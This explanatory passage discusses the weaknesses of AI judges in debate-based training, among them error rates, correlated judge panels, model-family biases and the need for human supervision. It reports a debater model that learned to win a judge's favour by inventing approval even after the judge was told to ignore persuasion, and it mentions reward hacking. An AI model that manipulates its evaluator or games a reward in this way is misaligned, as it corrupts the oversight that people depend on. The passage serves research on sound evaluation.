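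AI judges don't change between sessions unless the developer retrains or replaces them. If each session starts with an empty memory, a judge treats the thousandth kidney debate the same way as the first. But AI judges still make systematic errors. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, endorsing a wrong answer made up at least 70% of the AI judges' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and tasks. Instructions are a weak defence against persuasion. When Kenton and colleagues told the AI judge to ignore persuasive language, Alice, arguing without an opponent, still learned to win it over with invented approval.

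Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which by the *SLMJury* formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors. The best single judge did better than the panel. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found that a majority vote of five judges did not beat the best single judge. It cites a study in which a human voter agreed with twelve AI judges only 60.6% of the time when the judges were unanimous. In a medical evaluation described in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians.

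Judges from different companies' models may be less alike, but they have their own biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to the judge's model family in all four families it tested. Self-play should cancel a simple preference for related models, because the same model writes both sides, but not a shared leaning towards welfare. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, similar AI judges might vote almost unanimously, and the debaters would never learn that a large minority disagrees.

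AI judges also need human verdicts from time to time. Michael and colleagues recommend that people keep supervising an AI judge as the debaters improve and the subjects change, to limit reward hacking. If the same 200 people did this for years, the drift in their values would influence the debaters through the AI judge. But supervision takes far fewer verdicts than judging every debate, so the developer could get more of them from fresh judges. At 50 human verdicts a month, even using a new person for every verdict would take only 600 recruits a year.
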